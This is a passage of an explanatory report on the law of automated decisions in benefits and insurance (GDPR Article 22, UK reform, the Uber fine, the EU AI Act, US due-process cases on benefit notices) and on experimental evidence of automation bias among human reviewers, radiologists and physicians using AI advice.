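Two restrictions remain. Decisions based even partly on sensitive data still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. Disability benefit decisions nearly always involve health data, so the old approach largely survives for them. Organisations also can't automate significant decisions on the ground of "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of approved purposes for which they don't have to weigh the effects on individuals. The reform probably matters less to welfare agencies than to companies, because legislation could already authorise an agency to automate refusals.

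The British text deals with nominal reviewers better than the European one. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute a requirement that EU regulators had to read into the GDPR. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. But Article 22D allows ministers to specify what does and doesn't count as meaningful. They could rule out rubber-stamping, or approve a form of review that a court would have found inadequate.

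The ICO's draft definition of a decision creates another uncertainty. Under it, software makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it simply applies a rule that a human set in advance. The draft's example of simply applying a rule is a shop's payment system that accepts some cards and rejects others. On this reading, a program that calculates a benefit as £400 less half of earnings might not make a decision. The claimant whose £300 of earnings was entered as £3,000 would then have no right under Article 22C to have a person look at the result.

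That would be a serious gap, because fixed rules can go wrong on a huge scale, as they did in Colorado's benefits system. The ICO may not intend it, since the same draft counts working out someone's tax as a decision with legal effects, and that mostly means applying fixed rules. A final version should say whether benefit formulas are covered.

For decisions within the rules, the ICO's companion draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the result. The ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision and can take it outside the rules, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards on request. The person who intervenes must be able to change the decision and must consider new evidence from the claimant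 as well as the data the system used.

The organisation has a month to respond, and can take another two if the request is complex. That could be far too long for someone whose only income has stopped. *Goldberg* requires a hearing before payments stop, but the British rules contain no equivalent.

The reform also makes protection depend more on people knowing their rights, since a ban protects even those who have never heard of it. In the Netherlands, a survey by the data protection authority found that nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention, PPC Land reports. Awareness in Britain may differ, but there is little reason to expect it to be much higher among people who have just lost a benefit.

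### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the regulator, no human was involved in the process. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It went to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

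The Dutch authority objected to two practices. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to take detours to increase a fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the reasoning. These were automated individual decisions because no human took part in them, and they affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how the decisions worked.

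Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, CNA). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the fraud suspensions and other years. Uber says it ended the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022 (*Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, Nairametrics, 2026).

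The size of the fine depends more on Uber's turnover than on the number of drivers. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and the authority put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. The maximum was therefore roughly €1.78 billion, and Uber was fined a little under half of that.

Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, and the fine may be reduced or annulled. The company is still contesting its Dutch fines from 2023 and 2024. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge. The drivers receive none of the fine, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, says it is preparing a class action.

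The case shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive, but it does little to settle how much human involvement is enough, because the regulator found none, and that is the easiest situation to judge. If the appeal depends on Uber's claim that people took part in permanent deactivations, a court may have to examine what those people did, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023. Welfare agencies may not face fines in some member states, because the GDPR lets each state choose whether regulators can fine public authorities.

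### Proposals to change Article 22

The EU may relax the rule behind the fine. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal would change Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

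The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would become easier to use. At present, regulators consider whether a less intrusive method would work before they accept that automation is necessary. The proposal would let an organisation rely on automation alone even if a human could have taken the decision. Under that text, Uber could have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, whether or not it had staff to review them. It would still have needed to offer human intervention afterwards.

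The proposal isn't yet law. Member state governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed theirs (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) describes changes to the GDPR on matters such as pseudonymous data, scientific research and AI development, but none on automated decisions. An agency planning a system now should work from the existing Article 22.

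### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates listed "high-risk" uses of AI, whether the software decides alone or helps an official decide. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to help them examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but doesn't obviously cover a private insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment.

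Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, disregard it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. These organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

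In some ways, this is better than Article 22 for a claimant whose refusal an official signs without reading. The Act also covers systems that only support a human's decision, so the agency can't escape its duties by pointing to the signature. But neither article requires the official to review every case or gives the claimant a right to demand a human review. Being aware of automation bias also doesn't ensure that an official avoids it.

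A system on the Act's list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people never qualifies. An EU government with a tool like the Home Office's interview summariser might argue that a summary is preparatory, but that argument is weak if officials rely on the summary, because omitting a threat mentioned in the interview could change the decision.

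These duties do not yet apply to the listed uses. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package, which postponed them to 2 December 2027.

### Canada and the United States

Canada requires more human involvement when a system could do more harm. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists or replaces the judgement of federal officials. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire about its design and likely effects, and the answers place it at one of four levels.

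| Impact level | Expected effects | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A human |

This reserves reviewers' time for the decisions that do the most damage, and it avoids arguments over whether a decision was solely automated. But the department scores its own system and has an obvious interest in a Level II score. At the higher levels, an official can still make the final decision in name only. The directive is also an instruction from the government to its own departments. Parliament didn't enact it, and it doesn't bind provinces or private insurers.

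Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets out the US federal government's current instructions to agencies on AI. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects, including decisions about access to federal benefits. A recommendation can be a principal basis for a decision that a human signs, so the test is closer to the one in *SCHUFA* than to a literal reading of "solely". Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, operator training and human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal.

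Those last two words give agencies considerable discretion, and their chief AI officers can waive individual requirements. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration that had also told agencies to notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead of the AI. The current memorandum applies only to federal agencies. State governments run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so many people denied benefits by software must rely on state law.

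Some states have narrower laws on health insurers, but Colorado has made the most prominent attempt at a general law. In 2024, it passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026). The law would have required organisations to manage the risks of their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law on notice, records and human review.

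The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as health care, insurance, employment or public benefits. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), organisations must tell people when they are dealing with such a system, and must describe its role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can then correct false data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration". Unlike the right in Article 22, this one still applies when an official signed the original decision, provided that the software materially influenced it.

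Enforcement is much weaker. EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, points out that many organisations likely to use the technology are exempt, people can get human review only in some cases, and they can't sue a company for breaking the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation he thinks it can fix. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

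## Telling people what was decided and why

People usually have to ask for a human review or an appeal, and someone who doesn't know why she was refused can't easily tell whether to ask. For example, a claimant whose earnings of £300 were entered as £3,000 will see the mistake at once if the refusal letter shows that figure. But if the agency tells her only that she doesn't qualify, she may well assume that it calculated correctly.

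Across a whole programme, explaining decisions clearly can matter more than the quality of the tribunal. If only 5% of the 2,000 people the invented agency wrongly refuses appeal, even a perfect tribunal would correct only 100 of the errors. If clearer letters raised the share to 15%, a tribunal that got a third of these cases wrong would still correct 200.

For the same reason, a low number of appeals is weak evidence that an agency is deciding well. In May 2026, Nebraska became the first US state to apply a 2025 federal law that requires many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to prove 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity. KIOS's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* (2026) reports that the state's Medicaid director called the number of appeals "the ultimate bellwether" of whether the state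 had got the process right. The head of the state's association of health centres said the notices were confusing and left many people unsure whether the rules applied to them. People who are that unsure are unlikely to appeal, so confusing notices would lower the number of appeals and make the process look better than it is.

Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) describes a man with kidney cancer whose health plan told him he had lost his coverage because he wasn't working. He was too ill to work, and serious illness is a ground for exemption. He missed an appointment with a cancer specialist while uninsured.

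### What a notice must contain

US Medicaid regulations require agencies to give their reasons in writing and tell people about their right to a hearing. That is a minimum, and "you do not qualify" can pass for a reason. A notice that someone can use needs to include:

1. the outcome, with the amount and the date it takes effect
2. the facts the agency relied on, and where it got each of them
3. the rule it applied, and how the facts led to the result
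4. what the software did and what a person did
5. how to correct wrong data
6. how to appeal, by when, and who can help
7. whether payment continues during the appeal, and whether the person might have to repay it

If the agency is cutting an existing payment, the notice must also explain what has changed since the last decision, which Idaho failed to do for years.

### K.W. v. Armstrong

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor records each person's needs, and software uses the record to set a budget that caps the person's services. The state changed the formula in July 2011. According to the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), an appeal ruling in the class action that followed, the starting figure fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The software began adjusting budgets for people's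 living situation and stopped counting a need for help with mobility.

Many budgets fell that autumn. The letters gave the new amount and attributed it to an inventory of needs and a review of the case file, but didn't explain why it was lower. Someone whose needs hadn't changed since the year before could lose thousands of dollars and have no way of knowing that the formula was responsible.

The state proposed three new versions of the notice, and the trial judge, Lynn Winmill, rejected them all. The first, in 2012, attached each person's budget calculation. One participant's sheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and went on to her other needs. This was far more information than most agencies provide, but it showed only how the software reached this year's total, not why the total had changed. The second version listed things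 that might have affected the budget. In a ruling quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), Winmill objected that it didn't identify which of them had affected each person's budget.

The third version was much closer. Assessors could tick a box to show that they had "observed or verified" a change in someone's abilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, Winmill objected that an assessor could tick it based on someone else's comment and explain nothing. The participant would learn that he was recorded as being better at dressing himself, but not who had said so. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a space to explain how the change was verified. He was applying the Ninth Circuit's test of whether people have enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense".

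The lawsuit also exposed how the state had built the budget tool. Analysts began with 3,512 participants' records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one gave a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but the state had never checked how many people this affected. It had also abolished a form of human review that had raised 62% of the budgets it reconsidered. That figure suggests the review was useful, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask for a review.

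Participants could still appeal, but few could manage it. To get more money, they had to show a need related to "health and safety", which neither the law nor the department had defined. If the first review went against them, they received no reasons. They couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, because its publisher claimed copyright and feared that people would learn which answers to give. Yet assessors copied scores from the booklet by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people without help could appeal, a manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." At least 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them.

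Winmill held that the unreliable tool itself violated due process, as did the weak appeal process. He gave the state 90 days to produce four plans:

- to let participants see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence it required
- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly

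Getting a sound budget tool has been much harder than getting the ruling. Idaho agreed in a settlement to replace the old tool and chose the Supports Intensity Scale, but the assessment's publisher wouldn't release the user's manual to participants. In September 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that the state must disclose the manual or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

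In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found the department in civil contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, although Judge Winmill acknowledged that it had made serious efforts (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). The state was still choosing a tool that September, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In the meantime, the settlement let participants keep their earlier budgets if those were higher.

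### The Arkansas cases

Bradley Ledgerwood, an Arkansas man with cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of paid care a week based on a nurse's assessment. After the state started using an algorithm, he received 32 hours, though his condition hadn't changed. Brown, Richardson and colleagues describe his case in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*.

Some of the mistakes in Arkansas were in the code. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had mishandled diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A letter that accurately explained how the software reached its result would not have revealed either error to someone who didn't know how the state meant to count those conditions. To find the errors, someone had to compare the code with the method it was supposed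 to follow.

Ledgerwood and other residents won in the state courts on a different ground, that Arkansas hadn't properly told the public about the algorithm when it consulted on the new rules. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system in 2017, and the trial court made the ban permanent in 2018. A challenge to how a rule was made can protect everyone in a programme, including people who never complained, but the state can still consult properly and then adopt much the same method.

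Federal courts dealt with notices separately. In December 2022, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas, let three people pursue claims that officials had given them inadequate notice and appeals when cutting their home care, according to Health Law Weekly's *Eighth Circuit Allows Medicaid Beneficiaries’ Action Against Arkansas Officials over Benefit Reductions* (2022). The court held that they could sue because they were back on the programme and their care could be cut in the same way again. It didn't decide whether the notices were adequate.

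### Filyaw v. Corsi

On 18 April 2024, Nebraska wrote to Gillian Filyaw that her Medicaid would end because "income exceeds standards". The letter omitted the income the state had counted and the limit for a household of her size, according to *More Than 22K Nebraskans Had Medicaid Coverage Unconstitutionally Terminated Without Adequate Notice*, a summary of her complaint. She therefore couldn't check whether someone had misread a payslip or left out one of her children. She said 22,000 other people had received the same notice.

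The letter did explain that if she requested a hearing before the termination took effect, her coverage would continue until the hearing decision. She didn't request one, so her coverage ended on 1 May, and she sued in June.

In *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025), the Eighth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the dismissal of her case, holding that it was barred by sovereign immunity, which generally protects American states from lawsuits in federal court. People can still sue state officials if they allege a continuing breach of federal law and ask for a remedy that applies to the future. The majority held that any breach was complete when Filyaw received the letter and that her lack of coverage was only a lingering effect, so restoring it would repair a past wrong. It also found that she was unlikely to get the same letter again, since she would first have to qualify for Medicaid, apply and then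 earn too much.

The court therefore did not decide whether "income exceeds standards" is an adequate reason. When the trial judge refused her a temporary order, he thought the notices were probably adequate, but the appeal court didn't review that opinion. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 January 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Filyaw v. Corsi*), so it did not rule on the notices either.

Chief Judge Colloton's dissent seems more persuasive. The majority reasoned that Filyaw had been offered a hearing and hadn't taken it. But she alleged that the letter didn't tell her enough to use a hearing, and at that stage the court had to assume that this was true. Colloton thought the breach would continue until the state gave her proper notice. The majority's approach gives the least protection to people who understood the letter least, because the Arkansas claimants could sue only after appealing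 successfully. In the Eighth Circuit, the safest course is now to request a hearing before coverage ends, even if the stated reason for ending it makes no sense.

### What European law adds

In the EU, people can also ask for an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that fall under Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy.

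The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The claimant with the mistyped payslip, for instance, would learn that earnings of £300 would have entitled her to £250.

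Such comparisons are easy to understand, but their usefulness depends heavily on which one the organisation picks. If it tells her only that she would have qualified with two more children, she won't find the typing error, so it should also show her the data it used.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't rule out access in advance just because a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

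Winmill had weighed the publisher's interests in a similar way in Idaho, using the three factors from *Mathews*. He concluded that the risk of undetected errors mattered more, and that a confidentiality order covering only the scoring pages could prevent most of the harm to the publisher. In the European procedure, an authority may see material that the claimant never sees. That could work for checking a formula, but an official in Vienna can't know that a claimant's son moved out last autumn. Her own data should be much easier to obtain, because it isn't the company's secret. An agency buying software should settle these questions in the contract, or its supplier may leave once a court orders disclosure.

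Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision and the role a listed high-risk AI system played in it. This applies when the organisation based the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

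Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Article 86 right doesn't require a solely automated decision, so it can help someone whose refusal an official read and signed. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It probably doesn't cover a program that calculates a benefit from a fixed formula, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. The phrase "main elements" is vague enough that an agency could leave out the one entry that was wrong. Article 86 depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the EU has postponed the rules for those uses until December 2027, so claimants may not be able to use the right before then.

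### Rewriting a refusal

Suppose the invented agency sends a disabled woman this letter: "Your application to renew your home-care support has been refused. Reason: score below threshold." She can't tell which score this is, how far below the threshold she fell or what she could do about it. A usable version might read:

> We have decided not to renew your home-care support of £120 a week. It will stop on 1 June. Under regulation 12 of the Home Care Regulations, you need 40 points, and we have given you 35. From the assessor's visit on 3 March, you have 20 points for needing daily help with washing and dressing, 15 for needing help to move around indoors, and 10 for needing supervision to cook. We took off 10 points because council records from 2 February show that another adult lives with you and can help. Last year you had 45 points. The points system is the same, but last year we had no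 record of another adult in your home. A computer program took that item from council records and added up the points. No member of staff has checked it. If anything here is wrong, you can phone or write to us before 1 June. If no other adult lives with you, you have 45 points and we will renew your support. You can send a tenancy agreement or a letter from someone who knows you. You can also appeal to the tribunal, which is independent of us, until 1 July. If you appeal before 1 June, we will keep paying you until it decides, and you will not have to repay that money if you lose. The enclosed leaflet lists free advice services.

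Her son moved out in October, but the council hasn't updated its records. She can now see the error and knows that correcting it will change the result. The agency should also tell the council, or the program may import the same mistake next year.

A decision is easiest to explain when it comes from a points system. A machine learning model may have no fixed number of points for living alone, because the effect depends on everything else in the file. The agency can still list the main records it used and run the model again with the wrong record corrected. This shows the claimant whether the error mattered without disclosing the model's weights.

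If a model looks for fraud, an agency can reasonably worry that people will lie once they know what changes the result. That concern is much less convincing here, because the agency can ask for evidence of who lives in her home.

### When the rule itself is unlawful

The letter helps her find a wrong fact. Suppose instead that her son does live with her but works nights and can't help, and that the statute allows a deduction only for adults who provide care. The council's record is accurate, and the program has applied the agency's rule correctly. She may read the letter, agree that he lives there and give up, because few people would think to compare regulation 12 with the statute. The clear layout might even make the deduction look more legitimate.

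DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled People’s Constitutional Due Process Rights*, an article from a US disability rights group, describes a similar case in Washtenaw County, Michigan. An algorithm set the number of hours of care a person needed, and the county multiplied the hours by a fixed rate to set the person's budget. Until 2015 that money paid only for care workers' time, and people billed separately for costs such as transport. The county then made the same sum cover those costs too. A person with $600 a week, enough for 40 hours of care at $15 an hour, could afford only 36 hours if $60 now had to go to transport.

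A perfect notice would have shown her 40 hours multiplied by $15, for a total of $600, with no wrong input to correct. Five disabled people sued, and in 2020 the Sixth Circuit let them pursue their claim that the new method put them at serious risk of having to move into institutions, in breach of disability discrimination law. They needed lawyers who could challenge the method itself and a court that could stop the county from using it.

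## How automation bias affects people who check a machine

A clear letter can lead to a review of a mistaken refusal, but the reviewer still has to notice the mistake and be willing to correct it. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people often fail to do this, even when they know that the machine makes errors and have the correct information in front of them. But the results vary more than the term "automation bias" suggests. People accepted most of the machine's wrong outputs in some experiments, while in others they resisted many of them or ignored advice they should have taken.

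### Why people stop checking

Researchers used to study complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias, which concerns decisions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* brought the two together and gave attention a central role in both. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A reviewer with 60 refusals to clear and a phone that keeps ringing has to neglect something. Ignoring the phone brings a complaint within minutes, while skipping a check usually has no consequence because the machine is usually right.

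The output can also distort the judgement of someone who does check. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a figure that people see first pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose a claimant needs 40 points to keep her home-care support. An assessor who read the file with no score on the screen might give her 42. If the screen shows 35, the assessor may look for reasons why 35 could be right, find one or two, and settle on 38. The assessor would then refuse the claim despite having read the whole file.

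Disagreeing with the software also takes effort. Agreeing may need one click, while an override needs written reasons and perhaps a supervisor's approval. An override also exposes the reviewer to blame. If she overrides a refusal and the claimant turns out to be dishonest, she is on record as having ignored a warning. If she signs a wrongful refusal, the claimant may never appeal, and if he does, she can point to the software. She may therefore sign a decision she doubts, less because she failed to notice a problem than because signing is a fairly rational response to how her employer treats mistakes.

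Finally, a reliable machine teaches people to trust it. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 refusals thoroughly. If one in ten is wrong, she will almost certainly find at least one error. If the software improves until only one in 100 is wrong, the chance that she finds none at all is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

After a few weeks of checking the machine's decisions, a reviewer may reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere. If she checks less thoroughly, she learns even less, because every error she misses looks to her like a correct decision.

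More time would help reviewers who are too busy to check a decision, but it would do much less for those who check it and anchor on the score, or who see an error and fear the consequences of saying so.

### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka's NASA report describes it in detail. Each of 80 undergraduates completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when one of these events occurred and what to do about it. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes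 but the other instruments were always accurate.

The flights contained 100 such events. On six, the aid gave no prompt, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, or about 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students who flew without an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six misleading instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

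The students followed most of the aid's bad instructions even though they believed it was fallible. On average, they guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving the right instruction. This should worry any agency that hopes to prevent automation bias by reminding staff that software is fallible.

Aviation Today (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the aid helped overall: across all 100 events, students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 on average, against 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the averages were 83.0 and 71.9.

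The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but only because it was usually right. By the report's scoring, students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event that the aid handled properly and lost about 0.52 for each event that it didn't. If they had relied on it just as much but it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, the advantage would have disappeared. Even when an aid improves average accuracy, the people whose cases it gets wrong would have been better off if the official had never seen its output.

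A similar pattern appeared in medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields, focusing on software that supports clinical decisions. Most studies found that performance improved overall with such software, but Goddard and her colleagues warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. For example, a doctor might make the right diagnosis and then abandon it because the program disagrees. Average performance would still rise if the program helped two of her colleagues diagnose other patients correctly.

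### Radiologists beside wrong suggestions

The students in the simulator were amateurs, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested professionals. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

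| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestions were wrong, experienced radiologists rated mammograms much more accurately than inexperienced ones, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of these mammograms. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to accept a suggested rating that was too high, an error that in a clinic could send a healthy woman for further tests.

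The gap of 60 percentage points is between radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones. It doesn't show how much wrong advice lowered their accuracy compared with no advice. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have rated 60% of these images correctly, for example, correct advice would have raised accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 40.

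*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the researchers simulated the AI, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to supposed machine advice, not how they work with a particular product. The simulated AI's 30% error rate was also very high for a tool that a hospital would buy. The result could be misleading in either direction, because the frequent errors gave radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a better tool would, but they had only a short time to learn how reliable this one was.

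A later pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used a commercial AI tool and recorded where readers looked. As AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes, ten readers first interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers analysed 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The drop is large even though this study, unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, compared wrong advice with no advice.

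These were omission errors, since the readers missed what the machine had missed. Eye tracking showed that in cases with a missed cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These drops of roughly 6% and 4% seem too small to explain on their own why sensitivity fell by nearly half. Readers may have looked at the right place and, with no mark on it, taken it for normal tissue. For the same reason, a record of how long an official kept a file open would be weak evidence that she considered it.

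Among healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it, which is the opposite of what automation bias predicts. One possible reason is that the tool showed a suspicion score for each area it marked. On one normal mammogram, it marked three areas with scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on that mammogram when working alone, and two did with the AI.

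In both groups, readers asked for fewer women to come back in the second round, so some of the lost sensitivity could reflect a general reluctance to recall patients rather than trust in the AI when it didn't flag particular cancers. With ten readers and a fixed order of rounds, the study can't fully separate the two explanations. Chen's team still advised vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss a false alarm. The same reasoning suggests that a benefits official would find it easier to reject a bad fraud warning than to notice an exemption the software had missed.

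### Physicians and language models

A doctor using a language model has more to check than a radiologist who sees only a rating, because the model's output includes reasons for its advice. Those reasons can be both persuasive and wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested what happens when a language model's advice is wrong. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o.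 Half received the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the choice of next steps. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Flawed advice also reduced the share of cases in which physicians put the correct diagnosis first, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

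The average appears to cover all six cases. If so, it understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three flawed ones would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest couldn't be misled by advice they hadn't read, so the effect on those who did read it was probably larger still.

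The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make people immune to automation bias. It doesn't show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it. It also doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because nobody had to work without it.

Another experiment comes closer to answering that question. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, presumably in terms of odds, while incorrect advice made the professionals much less accurate than they were without help.

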